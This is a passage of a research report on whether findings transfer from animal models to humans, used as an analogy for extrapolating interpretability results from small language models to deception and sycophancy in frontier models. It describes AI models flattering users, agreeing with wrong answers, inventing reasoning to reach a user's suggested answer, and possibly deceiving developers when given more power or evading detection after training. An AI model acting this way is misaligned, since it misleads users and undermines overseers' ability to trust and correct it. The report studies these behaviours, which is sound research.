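More than half of the treatments were for circulatory diseases, which had an especially low approval rate. Without them, the overall approval rate would be about 10%. The rates for cancer and musculoskeletal diseases are very uncertain because they are based on only three and two approved treatments.

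The same paper reports an "86% concordance" between positive results in animals and in humans. This sounds as though 86% of the treatments that worked in animals also worked in people, but it is a ratio between two success rates:

share of clinical studies with a positive result ÷ share of animal studies with a positive result

For each of 62 treatments with at least five animal studies, Ineichen and colleagues divided the proportion of clinical studies that were positive by the proportion of animal studies that were positive. The pooled ratio was 0.86. (The methods section inverts this fraction, but animal studies were positive more often, so a ratio below 1 must have the clinical proportion as its numerator.) Across all studies of these treatments, 79% of the animal studies, 62% of the clinical studies and 50% of the randomised trials were positive. The ratio for randomised trials alone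 would therefore be about 0.64.

A high ratio doesn't show that animal studies can be used to tell good treatments from bad ones. Suppose treatment A succeeds in nine of ten animal studies and six of ten human studies, while treatment B succeeds in six of ten animal studies and nine of ten human studies. The ratios of human to animal success rates are 0.67 and 1.5, and their geometric mean is 1, a perfect score. But anyone choosing between the two based on the animal studies would pick A, which does worse in humans.

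The 5% and the 86% are compatible because they measure different things. The 5% is a share of all treatments, including the half that never reached a human study. The 86% comes from comparing studies, and a clinical study counted as positive if it reported a benefit on any outcome. Many early clinical studies are small and have no control group, so a treatment can have several positive results and then fail in a rigorous trial. Ineichen and colleagues suspect that this is what usually happens, although they also consider that strict requirements may keep useful treatments from being approved.

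Approval also depends on factors other than whether the animal findings hold in humans. Sueur (2026) points out in *The 5% Problem* that a treatment can fail because nobody funds it, because it is hard to manufacture or because the trial was badly designed. These explanations can't account for most of the losses, though. In *Is it possible to overcome issues of external validity*, Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga (2018) cite figures attributing 52% of failures in the middle and late stages of clinical trials to lack of efficacy and 24% to safety problems. Sueur also describes the 5% as a share of treatments that succeeded in animals, but Ineichen and colleagues counted all treatments tested in animals. Some of the 95% may therefore never have looked promising, and dropping those would be a success for the animal studies.

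For 31% of the treatments that reached a human study, the first animal experiment came out after the first clinical study, so doctors can't have been acting on the animal result. An earlier review by Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues (2019), *Animal to human translation*, found published success rates ranging from 0% to 100% and concluded that the evidence was too unreliable to determine the true rate. The 5% figure is not a sound general estimate of how often findings carry over from animals to humans, let alone from one language model to another.

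### The stroke drug NXY-059

In an ischaemic stroke, a clot blocks an artery in the brain. Researchers have reported about 500 treatments that protect the brain in animals with this kind of stroke. *Can Animal Models of Disease Reliably Inform Human Studies?* (van der Worp, Howells and colleagues, 2010) reviewed the field and found that only aspirin and very early use of a clot-dissolving drug had worked in patients.

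NXY-059 seemed likely to do better. It traps free radicals, reactive molecules that contribute to the death of brain cells. In 1999, academic and industry researchers had drawn up the STAIR criteria for the animal evidence a stroke drug should have before it is tried on patients. The criteria included results from two laboratories, from both sexes and from primates, and experiments with random allocation and blinding. Together, the studies of NXY-059 met all the criteria.

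Lees, Zivin and colleagues (2006) gave NXY-059 or a placebo to 1,722 patients within six hours of a stroke. Those who received the drug had slightly less disability. *NXY-059 for the treatment of acute ischemic stroke* (Shuaib, Lees and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial with 3,306 patients that was meant to confirm this result but found no benefit. The odds ratio for limiting disability was 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.83 to 1.06), where 1 means no effect. Deaths were equally common in both groups.

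Macleod, van der Worp and colleagues (2008), in *Evidence for the Efficacy of NXY-059 in Experimental Focal Cerebral Ischaemia*, then went back to the animal studies. Nine papers had measured infarcts, in 408 animals altogether, and on average the drug reduced their size by 43.3%. The benefit was much smaller in the experiments that best matched a good clinical trial:

| Feature of the experiment | Reduction with the feature | Reduction without it |
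|---|---|---|
| Random allocation to drug or control | 20.3% | 52.8% |
| Allocation concealed from the experimenters | 25.1% | 54.0% |
| Rats with high blood pressure | 17.6% | 47.8% |

Only one paper reported meeting all of the STAIR criteria for study quality. The drug had passed because different studies met different criteria, so most of the evidence for it came from experiments that lacked some of these safeguards.

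These comparisons can't show how much each safeguard matters, since only three of the nine papers reported random allocation and the studies differed in many other ways. For example, the drug reduced infarcts by 4.3% in the two studies that didn't name the anaesthetic, compared with 47.4% in the others, but omitting this detail presumably didn't cause the difference. Even the randomised experiments found a reduction of a fifth, so bias is probably not the whole explanation.

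The patients also differed from the animals. In the second trial, 77% of patients had a history of high blood pressure, compared with 7% of the animals. Patients received the drug after an average of 228 minutes, while the median delay in the animal studies was 145 minutes. In rabbits, early treatment improved behaviour, but treatment after three hours did not.

*Neuroprotection in Acute Ischemic Stroke* also cites later experiments by Antonic and colleagues, who found that NXY-059 did not protect human nerve cells grown from stem cells. The drug might therefore have failed even with perfect timing, though a dish of nerve cells has no blood vessels and can't reproduce everything that happens in a stroke. According to *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era*, the trial shows only that this drug did not help these patients at this dose and time, not that free radicals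 are irrelevant to stroke.

### Four causes of failure

NXY-059 had several problems, which is common, but they call for different remedies. Van der Worp and colleagues distinguish internal validity from external validity. An experiment has internal validity if the treatment caused the difference between the groups of animals. It has external validity if the result is a sound basis for conclusions about humans.

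Weak study design damages internal validity. If experimenters choose which rats get the drug, they may unintentionally give it to the healthier ones. Some researchers said they had allocated animals randomly when they had only picked them from the cage without a system. Selective publication also makes treatments look more beneficial than they are. Of 525 papers on animal stroke experiments, all but ten reported at least one significant effect, and van der Worp and colleagues estimate that publication bias accounts for about a third of the benefit reported in reviews.

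More rigorous animal studies can prevent some failures in humans by stopping useless drugs earlier, even if they do not produce more successes. Sueur observes that such studies tend to find smaller effects, and infers that better studies will not close the gap with humans. That conclusion doesn't follow, because if a drug does nothing for patients, an animal study that finds a smaller effect is closer to the truth.

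A second problem is that researchers often use young, healthy animals to study diseases of old, sick patients. Up to 75% of people with acute stroke have high blood pressure, but only about 10% of animal stroke studies used animals with it. Researchers have also tended to treat animals much sooner than doctors can treat patients. For five drugs that went on to clinical trials, the median delay in animals was ten minutes, and most patients would not have reached a hospital by then. Dirnagl, Bannach-Brown and McCann (2021) point out in *External validity in translational biomedicine* that laboratories keep mice so clean that their immune systems resemble those of newborn babies, while mice from pet shops have immune systems more like those of adult humans. Using older animals, treating them later and exposing them to ordinary germs would fix much of this, but would make experiments somewhat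 more expensive and less precise.

Sometimes an animal has the same symptoms as patients but from a different cause. Parkinson's disease slowly destroys cells that produce dopamine. Researchers have mostly imitated it by injuring these cells all at once, and have often given the treatment before or during the injury. A drug that protects cells from a sudden injury may do nothing against slow degeneration. The standard mouse for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles, carries 23 copies of a mutated human gene, but only about 3% of patients have mutations in that gene. Several drugs that helped the mice were antibiotics or general anti-inflammatory drugs, so they may have been treating infections rather than ALS. The same problem could arise with planted-behaviour models, because a language model trained to deceive may use a different mechanism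 from one that came to deceive on its own.

Researchers have three traditional terms for how well an animal represents a disease:

- **Face validity:** the animal's condition looks like the human one.
- **Construct validity:** it has the same underlying cause or mechanism.
- **Predictive validity:** treatments have the same effects in the animal as in humans.

The animals injured to imitate Parkinson's disease have some face validity but little construct validity. Ferreira, Veening-Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *Levelling the Translational Gap for Animal to Human Efficacy Data*, complain that these terms are vague enough to let researchers judge different animals by different standards, so they compared animals on eight specific aspects of a disease. For Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease, golden retrievers with a similar mutation resembled human patients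 more closely than the standard mouse did in the course of the disease and the damage to tissue. The mouse scored higher on drug testing and measures of outcome, partly because hardly anyone had done such studies in the dogs. A popular animal can therefore seem better validated because more people have used it.

Predictive validity matters most to patients but is hard to establish. Ferreira and colleagues found that two rodent models of type 2 diabetes correctly predicted whether drugs would lower blood sugar in humans, but they only looked at drugs already approved for humans. A model in which every drug appeared to work would have passed this test too, so the result doesn't show that the rodent models could be used to rule out an ineffective drug.

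The last cause is that humans and other species differ. The antibody TGN1412 seemed safe in monkeys, but all six human volunteers given a dose 500 times smaller had a severe immune reaction that began within minutes and led to organ failure. Later research traced this to immune cells that carry the antibody's target in humans but not in the monkeys. Natalizumab worked against multiple sclerosis in both animals and patients, but the animal studies could not reveal a severe side effect because it is caused by a virus that rodents don't have.

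A species difference matters only if it affects the step that a conclusion depends on, which is hard to know in advance. The worm is much further from us than the mouse, but its cell-death genes still led to correct conclusions about ours. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga conclude that most animal models are bound to fail because species differences can never be overcome. They are right that better experiments can't remove these differences, but that alone doesn't make a model fail.

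### Opposite conclusions from the same mice

Researchers can disagree about how similar two species are even when they have the same data. In *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013) measured gene activity in the white blood cells of people with burns, people with other serious injuries, and volunteers given endotoxin. They compared each group with mice that had similar injuries or had been given endotoxin. Nearly 150 clinical trials of drugs to block inflammation in critically ill patients had failed, and the researchers wanted to know whether relying on mice had contributed to the failures.

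One study took 4,918 genes whose activity had changed in injured humans and checked what the corresponding genes did in mice. The human responses to burns and to other injuries were very similar to each other (R² = 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match). Between humans and mice, R² was never above 0.09. Only 47% to 63% of the genes changed in the same direction in both species, when chance would give 50%.

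Takao and Miyakawa (2015) reanalysed the data in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, looking only at genes that had changed significantly in both species. The correlations ranged from 0.36 to 0.59, as The Hospitalist reported, and 77% to 93% of the genes changed in the same direction. Most of the contrast with the original analysis comes from the choice of genes, but part comes from reporting correlations rather than their squares, which would be only about 0.13 to 0.35.

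To see why, imagine 1,000 genes that change in humans. In mice, 100 of them respond, 85 in the same direction as in humans. The other 900 don't respond, and random variation makes half of them appear to go up and half down. Counting all 1,000 genes gives

(85 + 450) / 1,000 = 53.5% agreement

Counting only the 100 that changed in both species gives 85%. Both calculations are correct, because mice miss most of the human response but the part the two species share is fairly similar.

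The second figure has a serious weakness as a guide to predicting human responses from mice, because selecting the genes that changed in both species requires already knowing which ones changed in humans. A researcher with only mouse data would have to start from all the genes that changed in mice. Seok and colleagues tried this too, and the correlations involving mice rose to no more than 0.22.

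Their comparison was not entirely fair to mice. The patients' burns typically covered about half the body, but the mice's covered a quarter, because mice with much larger burns would not survive without intensive care. Mice also recovered within four days, while the patients' gene activity took months to return to normal. Mice also tolerate endotoxin far better than humans do. The lethal dose for most strains is 5 to 25 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, whereas 0.00003 milligrams per kilogram has caused shock in a person.

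*Defining the optimal animal model for translational research* (Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues, 2016), a third analysis, compared whole pathways, meaning groups of genes that work together, and used all the measured genes in each instead of selecting individual ones. On average, a pathway that changed in one dataset changed in the same way in another in 48% of cases when mice were compared with humans, and in 61% when one group of humans was compared with another. The results varied widely between types of mouse experiment. Mice infected with the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*, or with bacteria leaking from a punctured intestine, matched most of the human data as well as other humans did, while mice given endotoxin through a tube into the stomach showed no match.

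This suggests that asking whether "the mouse" resembles humans is too crude. But Weidner and colleagues identified the best-matching mice after seeing the human data, so their choice needs testing against data from new patients. Similar gene activity also doesn't guarantee that a treatment will work. Humans and the best-matching mice shared pathways that begin with Toll-like receptors, yet eritoran, a drug that blocks one of those receptors, had already failed in patients.

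### Do basic mechanisms carry over better?

These cases suggest that basic mechanisms carry over to humans better than treatments for complex conditions do. The evolutionary biologist Robert Perlman, whose work Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga discuss, gives a reason to expect this. Mice and other animals are useful for understanding processes that arose early in evolution, but less useful for understanding chronic diseases, which depend on the particular ways humans live and age.

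But comparing these three examples with a 5% approval rate exaggerates the difference between basic mechanisms and treatments. Ineichen and colleagues counted treatments that failed as well as those that succeeded, whereas the squid, worm and fly are famous because findings in them held in humans. Nobody has compiled a list of basic mechanisms that biologists found in one species and then failed to find in humans, so we don't know how often such mechanisms carry over.

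Some basic mechanisms do differ between species. Female mammals have two X chromosomes and males have one, so mammals need to balance the activity of the genes on them. They do this by shutting down one X chromosome in each female cell. Male fruit flies instead double the activity of their only X, and *C. elegans* worms with two X chromosomes halve the activity of both. This problem is as basic as cell death, but the sex chromosomes of these animals evolved separately, and so did the solutions. Someone who had studied only flies would have been wrong about humans. Whether a finding holds in another species seems to depend less on how basic the process is than on whether both species inherited it from a common ancestor and have kept it largely unchanged.

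More conditions also have to hold for a treatment to work in humans than for a mechanism to carry over from animals. For a stroke drug to work, the same process must damage the human brain, the drug must reach it at a safe dose, there must still be tissue to save when the patient arrives, the process must cause enough of the damage to matter, and saving tissue must reduce disability. If each of these five conditions had a 70% chance of holding, independently of the others, the drug would have a 17% chance of working (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Understanding the mechanism well helps with the first condition but may not help much with the rest.

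Claims that animals and humans share a mechanism have often held up, particularly when researchers had evidence of common ancestry and then checked the mechanism in humans. Predictions about how an intervention will affect a complex condition have a poor record, although some have held, including those for clot-dissolving drugs and natalizumab.

Language models lack the common ancestry that humans share with other animals, at least when different developers train them separately from random weights. Any similarity between them has to come from the design, the text and the training objective. This may be enough for simple mechanisms like induction heads, which researchers have found in many models. But using a direction or a circuit to stop a frontier model from deceiving people would be more like giving patients a treatment that worked in animals. The frontier model would need to have the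 same mechanism, its deception would have to depend on that mechanism, and suppressing it would have to leave no other route to the same behaviour. Backup heads in GPT-2 small took over when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, which is a reason to take the last condition seriously.

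## What would justify a conclusion about a distant case

Biologists could put a human cell-death gene into worms and see whether it worked there. Without such a check, anyone who draws a conclusion about one case from another has to assume the two are alike in whatever affects the result. Philosophers of science call the difficulty of justifying this assumption the problem of extrapolation. They have mostly written about animals and public policy, but it also arises when someone uses a circuit in GPT-2 small to draw a conclusion about deception in a frontier model.

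### The extrapolator's circle

The simplest approach is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this simple induction in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott observes that this approach would make extrapolation easiest to justify where researchers were most ignorant, because the less they know about two systems, the fewer differences they can name. For example, it would be easier to justify extending a finding from GPT-2 small to a secret commercial model than to a model that anyone can download and inspect.

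Evidence that the same mechanism operates in both cases would be a better justification, but it leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Suppose researchers have found that X causes Y in rats through an intermediate step, Z:

X → Z → Y

If researchers find that X causes Y in rats by causing Z, then to show that humans have the same mechanism, they would have to show that X causes Z and Z causes Y in humans. As Khosrowi explains in *Extrapolation of causal effects* (2019), they would then know that X causes Y in humans and would no longer need the rat results. If they can't show this, they have no good reason to think the rat results apply to humans.

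Anyone trying to escape the circle has to explain how partial knowledge of the target can show that the studied case is a suitable guide, when that knowledge is too limited to settle the question alone. *Models and mechanisms* adds that the explanation must work even when the two cases differ in ways that affect the result, as they nearly always do.

### Comparative process tracing

Steel's answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal step by step. They then compare it with the human mechanism only at the stages where a difference is likely and would change the result. They concentrate on late stages, because an early difference matters only if it affects something later.

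Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by moulds that spoil food. It caused cancer in rats but apparently not in mice, so researchers wanted to know which animal was the better guide to humans. They could not ethically feed it to people to find out. Liver cancer was more common among people exposed to aflatoxin, but many of these people also had hepatitis B, a leading cause of the same cancer. The researchers therefore compared the stages they could observe:

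1. Rats, mice and humans all convert aflatoxin B1 into the same product. Mice do this fastest, which on its own would suggest that they are at greater risk.
2. Mice then neutralise the product very efficiently, whereas rats and humans do not.
3. In rat liver cells, the product binds to DNA, and these cells have unusually many mutations of one particular type. Human cells in a dish develop the same type of mutation.
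4. In rats exposed to aflatoxin, activated cancer genes contained this mutation. Unexposed rats did not have it.

The comparison favoured the rat, although nobody had followed the whole process in a living person. It relied on a bottleneck, a stage through which any effect of the poison on cancer has to pass. If aflatoxin produces the DNA damage in human cells, any differences between humans and rats at earlier stages have not prevented it.

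This supports the conclusion that aflatoxin contributes to cancer in humans, but not an estimate of how much. Trott reports that the human cells had more of the DNA damage than the rats did, so the effect in rats might be a lower bound. But the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells were in living rats, so the difference may not be due to species.

### Objections from medicine

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, doubt that this method is reliable. One reason is that doctors often know only part of a mechanism. Doctors believed that extra heartbeats after a heart attack increased the risk of sudden death, so they expected drugs that suppressed the extra beats to save lives. In a randomised trial, 4.5% of patients who took encainide or flecainide died of irregular heart rhythms or cardiac arrest, compared with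 1.2% of those who took a placebo. The extra beats had looked like a bottleneck, but the drugs also affected the heart in a way nobody had suspected.

Mechanisms can also behave differently outside the laboratory. In laboratory tests, St John's wort, a herbal remedy, activates enzymes that break down many drugs and steroids, but a clinical study found that it did not lower the levels of certain steroids in people. Some mechanisms have opposite effects in different circumstances. For example, epilepsy drugs can cause seizures.

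Howick and colleagues also argue that comparative process tracing does not escape the circle. The comparisons for aflatoxin used studies of human cells, which they think made the rats redundant. But the rats still added something, because they connected the mutations seen in cells to tumours, which cells in a dish cannot show. Studies of human populations also helped, since the association between aflatoxin and liver cancer remained after researchers took hepatitis B into account, but no single source was sufficient. The objection about bottlenecks is harder to answer, because researchers need to know a good deal about humans before they can be confident that nothing bypasses a given stage.

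Howick and colleagues accept that knowledge of mechanisms can help, often as a warning against generalizing. The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, but then killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail elderly people have reduced liver function, so doctors should have suspected a problem. Even a long list of similarities may leave out the feature that matters, and one relevant difference can be enough to block a conclusion.

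### From canonical tasks to safety-relevant behaviour

The argument that findings on canonical tasks apply to deception or sycophancy in frontier models has four premises:

1. The circuit account is true of the simple case.
2. The target behaviour has a mechanism of the same kind.
3. The differences between the two cases do not matter to the conclusion.
4. The methods that worked on the simple case would also reveal the target's mechanism.

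Researchers have better evidence for some circuit accounts than biologists had for aflatoxin's effects in humans, because they could intervene directly on the networks. The account of modular addition covers nearly everything the network does, and researchers used the IOI account to predict correctly that repeating "Mary" would cause errors. But the IOI circuit failed its worst-case completeness tests, and other sets of connections can do the task.

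An incomplete account can still be useful if the conclusion depends only on the part that researchers have established. There is good evidence that the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers, but much weaker evidence that the 26 heads are the whole mechanism. Anyone who expects to stop a behaviour by removing its circuit needs the second claim to be true, and risks repeating the mistake about extra heartbeats.

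Whether deception has "a mechanism of the same kind" depends on how broadly we define the kind, as it does with the Clock and Pizza methods of addition. Many behaviours probably involve components that suppress one answer, but knowing this doesn't help much in predicting what a model will do. The best support for a shared mechanism comes from GPT-2 medium, where knowledge of the IOI circuit helped researchers correct the model's answers about coloured objects. But the two tasks are similar, and Wang and colleagues doubted that most behaviours have steps as distinct as those in the IOI circuit.

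The target also needs a clear definition. As Athéa and Heck point out in *Evaluating the Validity of Model Organisms* (2026), nobody can judge how well an animal represents a poorly defined condition. Researchers study depression using tests of rodent behaviour that have no direct human parallel, and accept them mainly because existing antidepressants reverse the behaviour. Deception poses a similar problem because its definitions differ on intent.

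The claim that the differences don't matter is the hardest to establish. Khosrowi distinguishes differences in how much of some factor is present, in how that factor affects the outcome, and in whether the two are connected at all. Suppose the effect of an extra year of school on test scores depends on hours of supplementary teaching, S:

effect = b + g × S

In the district that researchers studied, b = 3, g = 1 and S = 2, so the effect is 5 points. Another district has S = 4, and adjusting for this difference gives a prediction of 7 points. But if pupils there mock anyone who needs extra help, g might be −1, which would make the true effect −1 point. Researchers can easily count the hours of teaching in the new district, but to find g they might have to run an experiment there, which would reveal the effect directly and make the original study unnecessary.

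The negative mover heads in IOI make the correct name less likely in GPT-2 small but more likely in GPT-2 medium. A researcher who adjusted only for model size would have predicted the wrong effect.

If a mechanism recurs in several dissimilar cases, as induction heads do, that is the best reason to discount the differences between the cases studied and the target. But it is still indirect evidence about the target. *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* concludes that extrapolation is more reliable the more directly researchers establish that the mechanisms are similar. The choice of cases matters too. The statistician Margaret Hogg, whom Chasalow and Levy quote, held that only a random sample allows an argument "from representativeness which has been tested, to representativeness where no test is possible". The language models available for study are not a random sample, since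 developers release them for their own scientific or commercial reasons. Trott adds that it isn't clear what a representative sample of language models would be.

The premise about methods is more promising, because a method can generalize even when the mechanism it first revealed does not. Athéa and Heck note that biologists sometimes study an organism only to develop tools. Work on *C. elegans*, for instance, produced techniques for silencing chosen genes by RNA interference, which biologists now use in many other species. Patching can similarly be applied to activations on any task.

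A method restricts what researchers can observe. In studies of how rats sense touch with their whiskers, brain activity differed between anaesthetised and awake rats, and between awake rats whose heads were held still and those that moved freely. Patching works best with matched prompts and one-word answers, so researchers who rely on it will tend to study deception in that form. Its success on IOI shows that it can find a compact mechanism when there is one, but not how often it would miss the mechanism behind a long, misleading conversation.

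### An invented example

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "What is the capital of Australia? I'm sure it's Sydney", and the chatbot agrees, though it answers "Canberra" when the question is asked neutrally. Someone who has read about IOI might reason that GPT-2 small suppresses the repeated name so that it outputs the other one, and that the chatbot must similarly be suppressing the correct answer it would otherwise give. They might then expect that finding the chatbot's inhibition heads and switching them off would make it more honest.

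We can see problems with this inference without examining the chatbot. The inhibition heads in GPT-2 small rely mostly on a name's position in the prompt to direct attention away from it. "Canberra" does not appear in the user's message, so it has no position to avoid. The IOI circuit also suppresses whichever name is repeated. If the chatbot worked the same way, it would be less likely to say "Sydney" to a user who mentioned Sydney three times, but we would expect an insistent user to get more agreement.

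The inference becomes more plausible if the user writes, "Is it Canberra or Sydney? I'm sure it's Sydney." Both cities are now in the prompt, and inhibition heads could direct attention away from "Canberra". But the chatbot could also give the wrong answer because something raises the score of "Sydney". Here are some made-up scores for the two possibilities:

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Canberra minus Sydney |
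|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 8 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Right answer suppressed | 4 | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| User's answer boosted | 8 | 9 | 3 | −1 |

The gap between the two answers' scores, which is the usual measure in IOI experiments, is the same in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers need to compare each score with that of a third answer, such as "Melbourne", because adding the same amount to every score would leave the probabilities unchanged. Even a fall in the score of "Canberra" would not prove suppression, since the user's confidence might have prevented the chatbot from retrieving the fact.

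Researchers would therefore have to check several things in the chatbot itself:

1. It reliably gives the right answer to neutral versions of the question.
2. It still retrieves the right answer internally while agreeing with the user. A probe could suggest this, but researchers would also need an intervention, because a model can carry information that it doesn't use.
3. The score of "Canberra" falls compared with that of an unrelated answer.
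4. Certain heads cause the fall. Replacing their output with their output on the neutral question should restore the score.
5. These heads respond to the user's belief and not just to the word "Sydney". They should have little effect when the user only mentions having an aunt in Sydney.
6. No other components take over when researchers remove these heads.
7. The same heads matter for other facts, and for flattery that has no single right answer, such as praise for a bad poem.

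Comparative process tracing is meant to make some of these checks unnecessary. A transformer has a perfect bottleneck in the residual stream at the final position after the last layer, since everything that affects the next token must pass through it. But this stage is so close to the output that examining it adds little to what we can learn from the scores, and suppression and a failure to retrieve the fact could look the same there. Earlier stages would distinguish them better, but information can bypass any one head by going through others.

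If the chatbot passed every check, researchers would have good evidence of suppression, but almost none of it would come from GPT-2 small. The IOI work would have suggested what to look for and how to test it.

### Where the comparison with biology fails

Shared descent gives biologists a reason to expect similarities before they look. Athéa and Heck describe it as a background assumption that makes a generalisation plausible without guaranteeing it. For example, *Salpingoeca rosetta*, a relative of animals, has a gene resembling one that is important in animal synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. But the gene's protein is in the cell nucleus and does an unrelated job.

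Separately trained language models lack even this starting point. The main exception is a model made by further training an existing one. It starts with the earlier model's weights, so particular heads may well keep their functions.

Models also change much faster than species. The sodium channels that Hodgkin and Huxley described in 1952 still work the same way, whereas developers often replace a model within months. Chris Olah and colleagues, whom Trott quotes, wrote that if circuits turned out not to be universal, researchers would need to concentrate on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year".

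Developers may even change a model because of what researchers found. Steel describes a similar problem in social science, where an irrigation project let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year. This helped poor labourers at first, but landowners now needed to harvest quickly, so they rented machines and hired fewer people. The project had changed the economic relationships its early success depended on. Similarly, if developers trained a model until a known sign of deception disappeared, the model might come to deceive in another way, and the original description of the mechanism would no longer apply.

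In other respects, language models are much easier to study than people. Researchers with access to a model's weights can read every activation, change one head and rerun the same prompt with everything else unchanged. The closest equivalent in medicine is an n-of-1 trial, in which one patient alternates between treatment and control. Howick and colleagues point out that these trials avoid the problem of extrapolation, because the patient in the trial is usually the one the doctor wants to treat. But they only work for fairly stable, chronic conditions, whereas a model's weights don't change between runs, so researchers can repeat an experiment thousands of times without lasting effects.

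Researchers can also often study the target directly. Deliberately exposing people to aflatoxin would be unethical, but most experiments on language models face no equivalent obstacle. The developer of a frontier model can look for the mechanism in that model, although outside researchers often can't because they don't have the weights. When direct study is only partly possible, researchers could adapt what Dirnagl and colleagues recommend for medicine, which is to make the same measurements in animals and humans and see whether they agree.

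Trott considers the objection that automatic circuit-finding methods will make extrapolation unnecessary, since researchers could run them on each new model. Trott replies that a theory of how findings generalise would still help researchers describe what makes models alike or different. That is a good reason for scientists to want such a theory, but a developer deciding whether to release a particular model would need it less if the methods worked reliably.

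Direct study is not enough when the behaviour has not happened yet. Khosrowi distinguishes explaining an effect already observed from predicting the effect of something new. The aflatoxin research was explanatory, because people had already been exposed and developed cancer. As a contrast, Khosrowi imagines a programme that reduced malaria in one region by giving away insecticide-treated bed nets. Planners want to know whether it would work in another region, where some people might use the nets for fishing. They can't learn this from existing data on that region, because nobody there has received a net.

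Researchers can examine examples of flattery from a chatbot that already flatters its users, but they have no examples of deception from a model that has never deceived its developers and might do so only when given more power. Planners considering insecticide-treated nets for a new region could still test whether the insecticide kills local mosquitoes, and ask people what they would do with a net. Researchers could similarly check whether the model has abilities that deception would require, such as keeping track of what someone else believes. They would still have to extrapolate to conclude that the model would use those abilities to deceive.

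## What has been found inside models about sycophancy and deception

Many researchers study sycophancy and deception directly, in open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and in commercial versions of Claude. They mostly use patching, probes and steering. The question for this report is whether they also needed findings from earlier work on IOI, induction heads or arithmetic.

### Working backwards from a user's answer

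Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find cos(23423) and multiply the result by 5. The model can't work out this cosine directly. When the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4, Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which makes the final answer 4. In the attribution graph, features for the user's "4" and for the coming multiplication by 5 activated features for 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, which promoted the digit "8". Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for the division moved the model away from 0.8.

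The cosine is about 0.76 (with the angle in radians), so 0.8 is a reasonable guess, and one such answer doesn't prove that the model was following the user. The researchers therefore varied the suggested answer, and the model's written working consistently changed to reach the new one. When the problem instead needed the square root of 0.64, which the model can calculate, it got the right answer whatever the user suggested.

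This behaviour is closer to inventing reasons for someone else's answer than to sycophantic agreement, because the model doesn't know the right answer. Lindsey and colleagues call the example somewhat artificial and say they had a clear guess about what they would find. Their method takes the attention weights as given, so their graph can't explain why the model attends to the user's answer. They conjecture that features related to sycophancy are involved, in which case the graph covers the arithmetic in detail but leaves out the sycophancy.

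### Separate directions for agreement and praise

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* looks for sycophancy in directions rather than circuits. In a typical prompt, the user claims that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The direction for a behaviour is a simple difference:

direction = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

The persona vector method, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, automates this subtraction for character traits and treats sycophancy as a single trait. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* calculates separate directions for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user.

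In Qwen3-30B, the two kinds of agreement have almost the same direction in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, they are nearly at right angles, with a similarity of 0.07. The direction for praise stays nearly at right angles to both throughout. Adding any one of the three directions to the activations mainly changed the intended behaviour. The geometry was similar in four other models with between 4 and 70 billion parameters, and this steering also worked in two smaller models.

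Because praise and agreement are separate, a developer could stop a model from endorsing false sums and find that it still tells users they are brilliant. The split between agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false ones is harder to interpret. Only agreement with a false claim produces a false answer, so the directions may differ because the model represents that answer as wrong, rather than because it represents a wish to please. The paper leaves open how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty.

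### Heads that carry the user's opinion

The most detailed account of a sycophancy mechanism comes from Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They used multiple-choice science questions and three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each question they compared three prompts:

1. **Plain:** the question alone. The model correctly answers (D), helium.
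2. **Opinion:** the user adds "I believe the answer is (B)", which is hydrogen, and the model agrees.
3. **Swapped labels:** nobody gives an opinion, but helium is now (B) and hydrogen is (D). The model answers (B) because that is correct.

The model writes the same letter in the second and third cases for different reasons. Comparing them therefore lets researchers separate the effect of the opinion from the ordinary work of finding an answer. They patched activations from the plain run into each of the others and measured

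recovery = (score gap after patching − gap before patching) / (gap in the plain run − gap before patching)

where the gap is the score of the original letter minus the score of the new one. A recovery of 0 means that patching did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the original answer.

In Llama, patching the final position had almost no effect before layer 17 in the swapped-label run, but began to help at around layer 12 in the opinion run. Information about the user's opinion therefore reaches the final position several layers before the model retrieves an answer, and it changes which answer the model retrieves. In sentences where the model had always agreed with the user, patching four early heads cut the rate of agreement to 13.5%. Removing one of these "opinion heads" raised accuracy in the opinion run by up to 44 percentage points and lowered it on plain questions by at most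 6. In Mistral and Gemma, the effect was spread across more heads.

Chen and colleagues then changed how the user expressed the opinion:

| What the user does | Correlation between heads' effects | Top ten heads shared |
|---|---|---|
| Names a wrong answer to an open trivia question | 0.85 | 8 |
| Rejects the model's first answer and names another | 0.73 | 8 |
| Describes the wrong answer without naming it | 0.86 | 8 |
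| Only asks "Are you sure?" | 0.27 | 4 |

The first three rows compare each format with the original one, and the last compares "Are you sure?" with naming another answer. When the user gave no alternative, Llama relied on a largely different set of heads. Several of these heads encoded the model's original, correct answer, and restoring their earlier output brought that answer back. Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress the correct answer.

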